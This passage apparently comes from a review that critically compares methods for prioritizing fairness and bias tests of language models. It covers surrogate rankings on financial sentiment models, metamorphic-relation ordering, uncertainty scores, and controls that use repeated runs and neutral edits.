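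FinMA and DistilRoBERTa are sensitive to different kinds of change. About 41% of the pairs that reveal bias in FinMA change body and race, and DistilRoBERTa hardly ever changed its label on such pairs. DistilRoBERTa was most sensitive to changes of gender and body, which rarely changed FinMA's label. This helps explain why starting with the pairs that changed DistilRoBERTa's label was of little use.

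The figures also suggest a simpler ranking that needs no surrogate. A tester who ran all the body-and-race pairs first, and then gender-and-race pairs in random order, would have found about 44% of FinMA's bias-revealing pairs within a 20% budget. So the kind of change alone could account for nearly half of the surrogate ranking's advantage over random order. The tester would have to know which kind to start with, but a few hundred target calls on each kind would probably be enough to find out. Using DistilRoBERTa's shifts still raises recall substantially, from 44% to 73%.

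### The failure for FinGPT

With FinGPT as the target, the same ordering found about 34% of the bias-revealing pairs in the first 40% of the list, 5.86 percentage points less than random order. At a 20% budget, the effect size across the runs was 0, meaning the ranking did worse than every random order it was compared with. Chance cannot explain the shortfall, because FinGPT changed its label on about 7,500 pairs, and with that many, nearly all random orders find between 39% and 41% of them at a 40% budget.

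A random test of 34% of the pairs finds as many biased cases as the ranked test of 40% and needs no surrogate model, so the tester would have been better off without the ranking.

Reversing the ranking would not necessarily help. Hadj Kacem and colleagues report that the ranking did slightly better than random order at larger budgets. If it beats random order at an 80% budget, the last fifth of the list must contain less than a fifth of the bias-revealing pairs, so a tester who started from the bottom would also do worse than random at a 20% budget. In that case, FinGPT's biased pairs are concentrated in the middle of DistilRoBERTa's ranking.

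The cause remains unclear. One possibility is that the method for turning the task into a prompt, which came from FinMA's developers, suited FinGPT less well and made its labels less stable. FinGPT was also most sensitive to changes of gender and race, which almost never changed DistilRoBERTa's label.

### A signal that points the wrong way

The experiment also compared FinMA's bias-revealing pairs with FinGPT's shifts. The effect size was 0.16 for single changes and 0.18 for double changes, far below 0.5. FinMA tended to change its label on the pairs that moved FinGPT's probabilities least.

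A bank that has already tested FinGPT and kept the probabilities could reuse them, at no extra cost, to rank inputs for testing FinMA. Putting the pairs with the smallest FinGPT shifts first would give effect sizes of 0.84 and 0.82, nearly as good as those of the classifiers. The seemingly obvious order, largest shifts first, would on average put 82% to 84% of the unrevealing pairs ahead of each pair that reveals bias in FinMA. FinGPT's shifts are thus highly informative about FinMA, but only if the tester knows which way to sort them.

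The tester cannot determine the direction of the relation from the surrogate's outputs alone and needs some answers from the target. A small random sample is enough when the relation is strong. At FinMA's 3.23% rate, about 16 of 500 random pairs would reveal bias. If the surrogate's shifts were unrelated to FinMA's bias, the effect size in this sample would be 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.07, so a true value of 0.18 or 0.85 would be easy to detect. The sample is 0.4% of the pool, and its results count towards the test. It should include only one mutant per original, because mutants of the same sentence often give similar results. For a model that changes its label on 0.75% of pairs, the tester would need about 2,100 pairs to find 16 biased ones. If the estimate is close to 0.5, the tester has reason to keep the random order.

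Hadj Kacem and colleagues do not explain the reversal, and the mix of attributes accounts for at most part of it. Even if FinGPT's shifts had been smallest on every body-and-race pair, where FinMA was most biased, and largest on every gender-and-body pair, the difference in mix would reduce the effect size only to about 0.36. Either the two models are sensitive to different sentences, or there was an error in reading or matching their probabilities.

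### Overlaps that are too large or too small

According to Hadj Kacem and colleagues, the three classifiers share over 94% of their bias-revealing pairs. DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa share all of theirs, and their published bias rates are identical to the hundredth of a percentage point for each attribute and for hidden bias.

It is hard to believe that two separate models would agree exactly on about 940 of 125,161 pairs. Romero (2024), in *deberta-v3-ft-financial-news-sentiment-analysis*, lists the DeBERTa-v3 model at 142 million parameters, whereas DistilRoBERTa has 82 million and a different design. Hadj Kacem and colleagues give about 44 million for DeBERTa-v3, which probably excludes the table that converts tokens into numbers. A substitution usually changes a label when two labels have nearly equal scores, so even slight differences between models should lead to different results.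 The exact agreement suggests that one model's outputs entered the analysis twice, for example because a script loaded the same model under both names.

The error, if it is one, has little effect on the result for FinMA. Either way, a small classifier produced the ranking that found 73% of the biased pairs, and even a surrogate with 142 million parameters would need only about 2% as much compute per call as FinMA. The error matters more for the claim that inputs that reveal bias in one small model also reveal it in others, because that claim would then depend on a single comparison between FinBERT and one other classifier.

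FinMA and FinGPT have the opposite problem, sharing only nine bias-revealing pairs. If their label changes were unrelated, the expected number would be the pool size multiplied by the two bias rates, which is 125,161 × 3.23% × 5.97% ≈ 241 with the double-change rates and about 302 with the single-change rates. Allowing for the different kinds of change lowers the first figure to about 204, still more than 20 times the number observed.

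Two unrelated models would almost never overlap so little by chance. The low overlap fits with the reversed effect size, since FinGPT would rarely change its label on pairs that barely moved its probabilities. But a fault in the data could produce both results. The fault is not a simple random mismatch between FinGPT's outputs and the sentences, because the overlap should then have been close to the expected 200 to 300. Rerunning both generative models on a few hundred pairs that changed either model's label would show whether the pattern is real, and Hadj Kacem and colleagues have published their code.

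### What a replay on stored results can show

Hadj Kacem and colleagues ran all five models on every pair before comparing the orderings. To simulate each test, a program then went through the stored answers in a given order and counted the label changes. Running every pair is the only way to measure recall exactly, because recall depends on the total number of bias-revealing pairs in the pool. It also makes the comparison fair, since every ordering is applied to the same pairs and the same target answers.

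The 100 replays differ almost only in the random order, because the surrogate's probabilities are fixed and its ranking is practically the same each time. The reported p-values of around 10⁻¹⁸ are about as low as the statistical test can produce with 100 runs. They show that the ranking beats random order for FinMA on this pool, but not that it would do so for other models or texts. The experiment tested only two target models, and the method succeeded on one and failed on the other. The three surrogates gave such similar results that they hardly count as independent repetitions.

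A replay also makes it easy to pick the best result afterwards. The experiment tried three surrogates and three guided orderings on two targets, and the 73% in the paper's abstract is the highest recall for a large target at that budget. A tester with a new model has to choose the surrogate, distance measure and sorting direction before seeing the results. The tester also does not know how many biased pairs there are, so cannot tell from the ranked part of the test alone whether the test has found 73% of them or 15%.

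The published recall counts biased pairs rather than original sentences. Each original has 7.4 mutants on average, and if the target model is nearly undecided about an original, it may label many of the mutants differently. The first fifth of a ranked list could therefore contain most of the biased pairs but a smaller share of the originals behind them. A team that wants varied examples to study or repair would also need recall by original, which it could calculate from the stored answers.

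A stricter test would fix all the choices in advance and apply them to a target that was not used to develop the method. The tester would run the top-ranked inputs, then a random sample of the rest to estimate how much bias the ranking missed.

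## Experiments that rank kinds of change by how much they alter the text

In the data of Hadj Kacem and colleagues, a tester who started with the right kinds of demographic change would have found 44% of FinMA's bias-revealing pairs in a fifth of the tests, but would have needed some answers from the target model to learn which kinds those were. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (Giramata, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the order from the texts alone. It ranks eleven metamorphic relations, each of which defines one kind of change, and assumes that the relations that alter the text most will expose the most bias.

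The assumption comes from testing other software. *Data Diversity based Metamorphic Relation Prioritization* (2022) ranked relations for machine-learning programs by how much they changed the input data, and reported that testing in this order found a fault in 29% less time than testing in random order.

### Six scores for one pair of sentences

Giramata and colleagues compute six scores for each original-mutant pair, average each score over all the pairs under a relation, and add the six averages without weighting them. The relation with the highest total goes first. Two of the scores need only word counts, and the other four use small auxiliary models that take little compute. None of the scores requires running the target model.

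They illustrate the method with the original "The teacher explained the concept clearly" and the mutant "The engineer explained the idea effectively". The table applies their formulas to this pair and sets the results beside the values they published:

| Score | Formula | Auxiliary model | By the formula | As published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 1 − cosine of weighted word counts | None | 0.54 | 0.45 |
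| Vocabulary | 1 − distinct words / all words | None | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Named entities | 1 − shared entities / all distinct entities | Entity recogniser | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Meaning | 1 − cosine of embeddings | Embedding model | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Sentiment | Difference between sentiment scores | Sentiment classifier | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Emotional tone | Difference between tone scores | Emotion classifier | 0.00 | 0.00 |
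| Total | | | 1.94 | 2.67 |

The word-overlap score gives more weight to words that occur in fewer texts. When these two sentences are the only texts, the standard software weights a shared word at 1 and any other word at 1.405. "The" occurs twice in each sentence and "explained" once, so the dot product of the two lists of weighted counts is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Each list has a squared length of 4 + 1 + 3 × 1.405² ≈ 10.9. The cosine is 5 / 10.9 = 0.46, and the score is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54.

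The two sentences have 12 words, of which eight are distinct, so the vocabulary score is 1 − 8/12 = 0.33. The published count of nine includes "presented", which appears in neither sentence. The example treats "teacher" and "engineer" as named entities, and the sentences share neither, so the entity score is 1. An ordinary recogniser looks for names, dates and places and might find no entities here. Giramata and colleagues also say they implemented this score with a topic model, which groups words by theme and does not identify names.

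An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The example uses the made-up embeddings (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.4, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.985, not 0.92 as published, so the difference, which is one minus the cosine, is about 0.02. The sentiment scores are 0.80 and 0.75, and both sentences have the same tone.

The example's published total adds the two cosines, although the method subtracts them from 1. With the example's arithmetic, an exact copy of the original would score 2.42, almost as much as the 2.67 for the altered sentence. By the method's formulas, the copy would score 0.58 rather than 0, because the vocabulary score rises when two texts repeat the same words and so favours the least altered pairs. The scripts that Srinivasan (2025) published with the dataset *Prioritizing Metamorphic Relations for Bias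 Detection* should show which version produced the ranking.

Adding the scores without weights also lets those with the widest range dominate the total. In the example, the named-entity score makes up more than half of the 1.94 total, and the meaning score about 1%.

### The test on GPT-4.0 and LLaMA 3.0

Giramata and colleagues had GPT-4.0 write 500 questions about education, employment and healthcare, each mentioning two attributes such as age and occupation. One question was about the challenges an elderly teacher might face with new educational technologies. They then changed the questions using relations that remove, replace, add or move an attribute, or that paraphrase the text. They paired each original question with its changed version and ran both on GPT-4.0 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3.0, models that are now several generations old. A classifier labelled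 each response positive or negative, and a pair counted as a fairness fault if the two labels differed.

Two of the eleven relations have the same definition and the same example, which replaces a male nurse with a female one. The two paraphrasing relations also share an example about a veteran engineer that changes no demographic detail. If a model responds differently to such a paraphrase, that is not evidence of bias.

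The number of faults found also depends on the check used. In related work by the same group, Reddy and colleagues found up to 2,200 violations by comparing the tone of responses and fewer than 500 by comparing their sentiment. A ranking of changes that works for one check may not work for the other.

The paper gives the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, as 0.7 in one passage and 0 in another. At 0.7, with one response per prompt, some of the label changes would be due to chance. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) repeated 99,099 failed tests from tasks unrelated to bias nine times each, and only 28% failed in all ten runs.

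### Results and a slow start

Giramata and colleagues report that their ranking improved fault detection by 22% over random order and by 12% over an order based on edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Compared with random order, it needed 15.8% fewer pairs to reach the first failure on GPT-4.0 and 14.3% fewer on LLaMA. The fault detection rate rose as follows:

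| Relations run | GPT-4.0 | LLaMA 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

On GPT-4.0 the rate was still only 0.05 after three relations, so a tester who stopped there would have found very little. One of the first relations in the ranking was paraphrasing, which changes many words but need not change anything about a person.

The third comparison was with a fault-based order, which uses the test results to pick the relation that adds the most new faults at each step. The method comes from *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021). On GPT-4.0, this order began with relations that replace or remove attributes, and its rate was 0.26 after the first one. Giramata and colleagues call it a theoretical upper bound, but their own ranking overtook it on LLaMA after the fifth relation. This can happen because picking the best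 relation at each step does not always produce the best set.

The figures for the first failure are hard to reconcile with these rates. One relation covers about an eleventh of the pairs, so a rate of 0.26 after one relation must be a share of that relation's own pairs. A tester should need about 45 pairs to reach the first failure if 2% of 500 pairs fail, but only about four if 26% fail. Yet the paper reports that the fault-based order needed only 3.43% fewer pairs than the new ranking on GPT-4.0.

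The size of the improvement is also unclear. After eight relations on GPT-4.0, the new ranking had a rate of 0.38, against 0.30 for random order and 0.12 for edit distance. This makes it 27% better than random order and more than three times as good as edit distance, not 12% better. Giramata's master's thesis, *Metamorphic Testing Prioritization for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models*, reports an advantage over random order of 91.6% at the first relation, which shrinks to 21.05% by the fifth. This is hard to reconcile with the slow start on GPT-4.0. The thesis and the paper may use different tests, since Srinivasan describes 4,700 cases made from templates instead of 500 questions written by a model.

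The random baseline is the average of 1,000 random orders. The paper does not report what share of those orders did at least as well as the new ranking, so readers cannot judge how easily luck could have produced the result. With only eleven relations to arrange, chance could plausibly produce a good order. Testing two models only partly addresses this, because a ranking computed from the prompts is the same for both.

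Giramata and colleagues began with ten candidate scores and kept the six that correlated best with fairness violations in 500 test cases. If the main experiment reused those cases, its results overstate how well the scores would do on new ones.

### An edit-distance baseline that runs backwards

For the edit-distance order, Giramata and colleagues score each pair as

1 − d / (length of the longer text),

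where d is the edit distance, and run the relations with the highest scores first. But this formula measures similarity. One of their examples changes "male" to "female" in a 48-character request to assess a loan application. The edit distance is 2 and the longer text has 50 characters, so the score is 0.96. Another deletes "young, African-American female" from a 100-character sentence, which removes 31 characters including a space and gives a score of 0.69. The baseline therefore puts the smaller change first, although the hypothesis under test is that larger changes reveal more bias.

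This may explain why the baseline did so much worse than random order on GPT-4.0. Running the relations in the opposite order might have beaten random order and perhaps matched the six scores. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show that the six scores and their auxiliary models are better than counting changed characters.

The difference in running time could be large. Ranking by edit distance took 0.22 seconds. The time for the six scores is 4.554 seconds in the paper's text but 4,554 seconds, or about 76 minutes, in its table. One mutant per question under each relation would make 5,500 pairs. The table's figure would then be about 0.8 seconds per pair, which is plausible for several auxiliary models on an ordinary computer, while the text's figure would be less than a thousandth of a second. The fault-based order took 66,030 seconds, presumably because it required running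 the target model on every pair. If the table is right, ranking with the six scores took about 7% as long.

### What a ranking of whole relations gains and loses

A ranking based on the prompts needs no calls to the target model, so the tester can prepare it before a new model is available and reuse it for every later one. Since each relation's score is an average, a sample of perhaps a hundred pairs per relation would probably give much the same order in far less time. Scoring the models' responses instead would save no calls. Srinivasan describes the scores as measures of the responses, although the instructions for reproducing the work apply them to the prompts.

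A fixed order cannot adapt to the model being tested. FinMA and FinGPT, for example, were most sensitive to different kinds of change, so no single order is best for both.

Every input under a relation also gets the same priority. The best first relation on GPT-4.0 had a rate of only 0.26, so about 370 of its 500 pairs revealed no bias, and the ranking can't be used to tell which ones. Testing one whole relation at a time also means running all the original inputs at the start. If every relation uses the same 500 questions, running three of the eleven relations takes 2,000 of the 6,000 calls in a full test, which is 33% of the calls for 27% of the pairs.

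A short trial on the target model might do better than any of these orders. Twenty random pairs under each relation would total 220, or 4% of the pool. A relation that fails 26% of the time would produce about five failures in twenty pairs, and one that fails 2% of the time would usually produce none. Giramata and colleagues did not include such a trial among their baselines.

### Other ways to choose relations

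No other group appears to have replicated the ranking by late 2026. Research on choosing relations has continued, but it mostly concerns robustness, meaning whether a model's answer stays the same despite typing errors, synonyms and similar changes.

Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, used genetic algorithms to choose groups of relations. The groups could include any of 240 basic relations and combinations of them. The program started with random groups, ran the target model on sample texts, and then recombined and altered the groups that exposed many failures while using few tokens. On Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all four algorithms they tried outperformed random search.

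Their scoring favours small changes to the text, the opposite of what Giramata and colleagues assume. The score is a relation's failure rate multiplied by the similarity between the original and altered text. For example, a relation with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29. Another has a failure rate of 0.68 but scores only 0.07, because it makes the text almost unreadable and the similarity is just 0.11.

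Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests with 36 relations and found failure rates from 0% to 80%, depending on the relation. When they checked a sample of the failures by hand, only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the text too much or too little. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the tool used in these tests, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% across relations and tasks. A ranking that rewards large changes could therefore put the relations with the most false alarms first.

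The search by Hyun and colleagues also takes a lot of computation, because it queries the target model to evaluate each group. One run used about 3.5 million tokens, equivalent to 17,500 prompts of 200 tokens each. The slowest algorithm took 12 to 18 hours on a sentiment task. The search is worthwhile only if testers can reuse the relations it chooses. The results give some reason to expect this, since the same few changes, such as writing "meet" as "m33t", were among the most effective on both models and both tasks. Hyun and colleagues leave fairness to future work.

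A more cautious approach is to spread the tests out. In *PSALM*, Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) divided the possible tests under a relation into groups and drew from each in proportion to its size. They proved that this is never less effective at detecting faults than random selection, however the tester forms the groups. Their experiments used eight conventional programs, not language models. If the idea were extended to the eleven fairness relations, a tester with a budget of 1,100 pairs would take 100 from each relation instead of all the pairs under the top two. This would give up the gain from a good ranking but avoid using the whole budget on paraphrases.

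## Comparative studies of uncertainty scores, and whether they find bias or instability

A tester can also rank inputs by how uncertain a model is about its answer. Researchers developed most uncertainty scores to find wrong answers early, and have tested them mainly on images and program code. However, a wrong answer is not necessarily biased, and an uncertain model may change its label after almost any edit to the input.

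### Seven scores for predicting errors

Four common scores need only the model's class probabilities: margin, confidence, entropy and DeepGini. Confidence is the highest probability. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the labels. DeepGini is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which equals the chance that two labels picked at random according to those probabilities would differ.

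Suppose a model gives the three sentiment labels probabilities of 0.49, 0.47 and 0.04 for text A, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for text B:

| Score | Formula | Text A | Text B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | highest p | 0.49 | 0.50 | A |
| Margin | highest p − second-highest p | 0.02 | 0.25 | A |
| Entropy | −Σ p_i × log₂ p_i | 1.20 | 1.50 | B |
| DeepGini | 1 − Σ p_i² | 0.537 | 0.625 | B |

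The margin is the most relevant of the four scores for a bias test. An edit changes the label of text A if it moves slightly more than 0.01 of probability from the first label to the second, while text B needs a move of more than 0.125. Entropy and DeepGini would rank text B first, even though its label is harder to change.

If there are only two labels, all four scores give the same order, as Dang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Test Input Prioritization for Machine Learning Classifiers*. Each score then depends only on how close the higher probability is to 0.5.

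The other three are surprise scores, which compare the model's internal activations on an input with its activations on training examples. Likelihood-based surprise (LSA) is the negative logarithm of how common such activations are within the predicted class. Distance-based surprise (DSA) is the distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class divided by the distance to the nearest example of any other class. An input 2 units from its own class and 4 from another scores 0.5, and if the distances were reversed it would score 2. Mahalanobis surprise (MDSA) is the squared distance from the average of the predicted class, adjusted for how much the class varies in each direction. Testers need the training data and access to the model's internals to compute any of these scores, so they can't use them on commercial models that return only text.

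### Which scores found errors in code models

Asgari and colleagues compared all seven scores on three tasks: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, detecting security vulnerabilities, and finding passages that will be hard to maintain, known as technical debt. They tested 17 models fine-tuned from 12 base models. They combined each score with 12 strategies for choosing inputs and used simple random choice as a thirteenth strategy. They chose 200 inputs in each run and repeated each run 30 times. They counted a label as a failure if it differed from the reference label.

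The table shows the typical number of failures in 200 tests. DeepEST is a strategy that chooses inputs one after another, partly by their similarity to those already chosen:

| Task | Random | DeepEST with margin | DeepEST with DSA | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate code | 40.6 | 76.6 | 88.4 | 96.8 |
| Technical debt | 79.8 | 101.9 | 119.3 | 126.2 |
| Vulnerabilities | 77.0 | 94.5 | 74.9 | 95.2 |

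The margin helped on every task, while DSA beat random choice on two and did slightly worse on the third. DSA was also less reliable within a task. On duplicate code, the middle half of DeepEST's results spanned about 76 failures with DSA and 18 with the margin. Across all tasks and budgets from 50 to 800 inputs, the margin and confidence ranked best for finding failures.

Small differences between scores mean little here. The duplicate code task has two labels, so confidence and margin rank its inputs identically, yet one strategy found 83 failures using confidence scores and 92 using margin scores. The difference must come from chance or from how the strategy converts scores into selection probabilities.

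Surprise scores were more useful for estimating accuracy. One strategy divides the inputs into groups by score and samples from each group. On duplicate code, its typical error was 4.7 percentage points when it grouped by confidence and 1.9 when it grouped by DSA, compared with 2.5 for random choice. The corresponding errors were 4.4, 2.2 and 3.4 on technical debt, and 4.1, 2.9 and 3.4 on vulnerabilities. The strategy that estimated accuracy best spreads its groups over the whole range of scores. Its errors were 1.9 to 3.3 points whichever score it used, but it found hardly more failures than random choice.

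These gains do not carry over directly to bias testing. In the code tasks, 20% to 40% of the inputs in random samples were failures, so even a perfect ranking could have found only 2.5 to 5 times as many. When 2% of pairs reveal bias, a perfect ranking could find fifty times as many as random sampling, but it would have to place them above far more pairs that reveal none. All seven scores also require running the target model first.

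*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), helps explain why no single score is always best. A small margin identifies inputs near the boundary between two labels, but misses inputs that are unlike the training data and that the model confidently misclassifies. Scores based on distance from the training data can find those inputs, but miss familiar ones near the boundary. Li and colleagues' method combines both kinds of information. It ranked misclassified inputs better than 23 other methods in 14 of 18 comparisons and came second in the other four. Similarly, an unusual demographic term might cause a large shift in the model's output on a text it had classified confidently, and the margin on the original text would not predict that shift.

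### Earlier fairness rankings

Researchers ranked fairness tests on tables of personal data, such as census or loan records, before they applied such rankings to language models. They used the rankings to look for good starting points from which a search program could find further cases of discrimination.

Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, trained a second copy of the classifier on data in which they had altered the protected attributes, for example by switching men and women. When four existing search programs started from records on which the two classifiers disagreed, they found an average of 3,038 discriminatory cases, up from 1,803. The method requires retraining the model, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

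*FIPSER* (2024), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, ranks starting records by the importance of their features and their potential for further changes. Adding this ranking to the leading search method improved effectiveness by 45% and efficiency by 11%.

Dang and colleagues built MLPrior for five kinds of traditional classifier, including decision trees and logistic regression. It alters the model in 100 ways and each input in 20 ways, records which alterations change the prediction, and trains a ranking model on these results and each person's attributes. To test fairness, they switched the gender in half of the records, or moved people between the young and middle-aged groups, and kept the original labels. They scored each ranking by how early the misclassified records appeared, on a scale where random order scores about 0.5 and higher is better. MLPrior averaged 0.81, about 15% better than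 the uncertainty scores, at 0.70, and 63% better than random order.

However, the MLPrior experiment counted every wrong prediction as a failure, whether or not the change of gender had affected it. It therefore included records that the classifier got wrong both before and after the change, and left out records where the change turned a wrong prediction into a right one. The result shows that MLPrior finds errors in records with altered demographics, which is weaker evidence that it finds bias than the name "fairness dataset" suggests.

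### Why a small margin attracts flips of every kind

Any edit that shifts the probabilities enough to overcome the margin flips the label, so ranking by margin finds inputs whose label would flip after a trivial edit, such as a synonym or a comma, as well as those whose label would flip after a demographic change.

A simple model shows the consequences. Suppose that harmless rewording moves the gap between "positive" and "negative" by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. A demographic change moves it by the same kind of random amount, plus a consistent 0.02 towards "negative". If the shifts follow a normal distribution, texts that start out positive flip at these rates:

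| Margin | Neutral edit | Demographic edit | Share of demographic flips above the neutral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34.5% | 50.0% | 31% |
| 0.10 | 2.3% | 5.5% | 58% |
| 0.20 | 0.003% | 0.016% | 80% |

Testing the smallest margins first finds far more flips, and more flips in excess of the neutral rate. But it also lowers the proportion of flips that demographic bias explains, so a tester who counts every flip as bias would overstate bias most at the top of the ranked list.

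Texts that start negative make the bias even harder to see. At a margin of 0.02, the demographic change flips only 21% of them, because the consistent shift pushes them further from the boundary. If half the texts start positive and half negative, the overall flip rate is 35.6%, barely above the neutral rate of 34.5%. The bias is obvious only from the direction of the flips, since half the positive texts turn negative while a fifth of the negative texts turn positive.

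### Comparing with repeated runs

The simplest control is to run the same text twice. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with AI agents that make clinical decisions, such as whether to admit a patient or prescribe an opioid. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each on their main model and compared every pair of runs. The decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

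On the main model, all the instability came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. The other 75 gave the same result all ten times. A good uncertainty ranking would put those 21 first, whether or not the model treats patients differently by race or gender.

The connection with DeepGini is exact in one case. If a model chooses one of two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is also the DeepGini score. Now suppose the probability of an action is p for one group and q for another. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate between the two versions is

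½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, the two rates of self-disagreement are 42% and 48%. The expected flip rate is their average, 45%, plus 1 percentage point for the demographic difference. A ten-point gap in how often patients receive a treatment would barely change the flip rate, so a flip rate no higher than the rate of self-disagreement is not evidence that a model is fair.

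Greedy decoding removes much of this noise. Setting the temperature to 0 eliminated it in three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own hardware, though a model on a commercial service still gave different answers to the same text in 2.3% of comparisons. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same text can change its answer when someone replaces a word with a synonym.

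### Comparing with neutral edits

To separate a demographic effect from general sensitivity to wording, the tester needs a second mutant of each original, made with a neutral edit of similar size. The tester can then estimate the demographic effect by subtracting the flip rate under the neutral edit from the flip rate under the demographic edit.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) applied this control to 919 medical exam questions for which the patient's gender should not matter. In one version they swapped every gendered word, and in another they had a language model paraphrase a sentence while changing about the same share of tokens. *When Names Change Verdicts* used 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym:

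| Study | Models | Flips, demographic edit | Flips, neutral edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| *When Names Change Verdicts* | 11 models | 2.2% | about 5% |

For the smaller DeepSeek model, a tester without the control would have reported gender bias in one question out of seven. The excess over the control was 0.8 percentage points, which chance could easily produce. The reported p-value implies that a true excess of up to about 3 points would also fit the data, so the test does not rule out an effect of gender. For the larger model, the excess of 1.4 points was statistically significant but accounted for only a fifth of the flips.

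The comparison in *When Names Change Verdicts* is weaker because the neutral edits were not matched in size to the demographic ones. The neutral rate was more than twice the demographic rate, which suggests that the two sets of pairs differed in other ways or that training has made these models particularly stable when names change.

Bias tests need to compare edits of similar size, because larger edits can change more answers. When Yang and colleagues asked a Llama model whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, while those that changed 60% flipped 14%. They also repeated an earlier study of how Llama models react to changes in a patient's gender or writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than that of a matched paraphrase. All five involved expressive language, such as exclamations, and none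 involved gender. Repeated runs are not a substitute for neutral edits as a baseline. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated runs, but 12 of those no longer stood out when compared with paraphrases.

The control may be too strict, because paraphrases can slightly alter the meaning of a medical text, which raises the neutral flip rate and can hide a real demographic effect. Many of these tests also used only 100 cases. The method can still detect strong effects. When Yang and colleagues asked the Llama models whether the patient was male, swapping the gender flipped 87% and 96% of the answers, far more than paraphrasing did.

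Tests that add demographic information, rather than replace it, need the same control. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that demographic prefixes changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers to clinical questions (20.3%), and treats these changes as signals for further review. A neutral prefix of the same length would be a suitable comparison. Yang and colleagues used one that mentioned a family member coming to the appointment.

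### Adding the control to a ranked test

Hadj Kacem and colleagues report no neutral-edit control, so it is unclear how many of the flips at the top of their ranking reflect bias. Adding one takes some care, because the ranking can distort the comparison. If a tester chooses the pairs with the largest demographic shifts and then paraphrases only those originals, the demographic edits have an advantage because they were selected after they happened to move the surrogate a lot, whereas the paraphrases were not selected by their effect.

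A fairer method is to make one neutral mutant for every pair in the pool, rank the demographic and neutral mutants separately by the surrogate's shifts, and compare flip rates in the top fifth of each list. For FinMA, running DistilRoBERTa on 125,161 neutral mutants would add about 1% to the computation for a full test. Running FinMA on a random 2,000 from the top fifth of the neutral list would add another 1.4%, if the test already covers the originals. Writing the paraphrases takes extra work, though a list of synonyms might be enough for one-word substitutions. The problem does not arise when the tester ranks by the margin on the original, because that score is the same for both mutants.

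The tester could also subtract the neutral shift from the demographic shift and rank texts by the difference. This should move texts that are sensitive to every edit down the list. One paraphrase gives only a rough estimate of a text's general sensitivity, so averaging the neutral shift over several paraphrases would work better, and with a small surrogate it would still take little compute.

### Substitutions that change what the text says

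A neutral edit does not solve every problem, because some demographic substitutions also change the facts in ways that a grammar check would not catch. The dictionary that Hadj Kacem and colleagues used swaps "American" with "Chinese". In a sentence about people, this may change only their nationality. But a report that Chinese exports have fallen describes a different event from one about American exports, and it may be reasonable for a model trained on US financial news to rate the two differently. The dictionary also swaps "Black" with "White", which could turn "Black Friday sales" into "White Friday sales".

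The swap from "CEO" to "Assistant", which counts as a change of gender, also changes how much the speaker is likely to know. *When Names Change Verdicts* suggests that this alone could have a large effect. Changing the authority of a source, such as from a large bank's top analyst to a retail investor's blog, flipped 22.6% of investment recommendations, while demographic swaps flipped no more than 4.7% of decisions in any of the ten domains. The study counts the authority flips as bias too, although an investor could reasonably give more weight to a better-informed source, and either way the flips are not evidence of gender bias.

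Ranking by prediction shift may bring such pairs to the top. A surrogate trained to judge financial news should respond more strongly to a change in the news than to a change of pronoun alone, and the target is likely to respond to the same change in meaning. The ranking would then predict the target's flips well for a reason unrelated to bias. This could account for part of the 73% recall for FinMA, but the published results do not show how much.

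Differences in edit size may also affect comparisons between attributes. FinMA changed its label on 9.23% of single changes to body terms, compared with 2.77% for gender and 3.25% for race. Some of this difference may come from edit size if many body substitutions add a word instead of replacing one, as the change from "man" to "autistic man" does.

A tester can estimate the scale of the problem by having people judge whether the substitution changed the facts in 100 flipped pairs from the top of the ranking and 100 from the rest, without telling them which are which. If invalid pairs are more common at the top, the recall figure overstates how well the ranking finds bias. Reporting pronouns and first names separately from occupations and nationalities would also help.

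### Whether borderline cases should still come first

Defenders of margin-based ranking can reply that borderline cases are where unequal treatment changes outcomes. An applicant with an excellent credit record may get a loan whatever their race, while a small disadvantage can decide the outcome for someone who only just qualifies. The model with a consistent shift of 0.02 supports this reply, because the flips above the neutral rate were also most common at the smallest margins.

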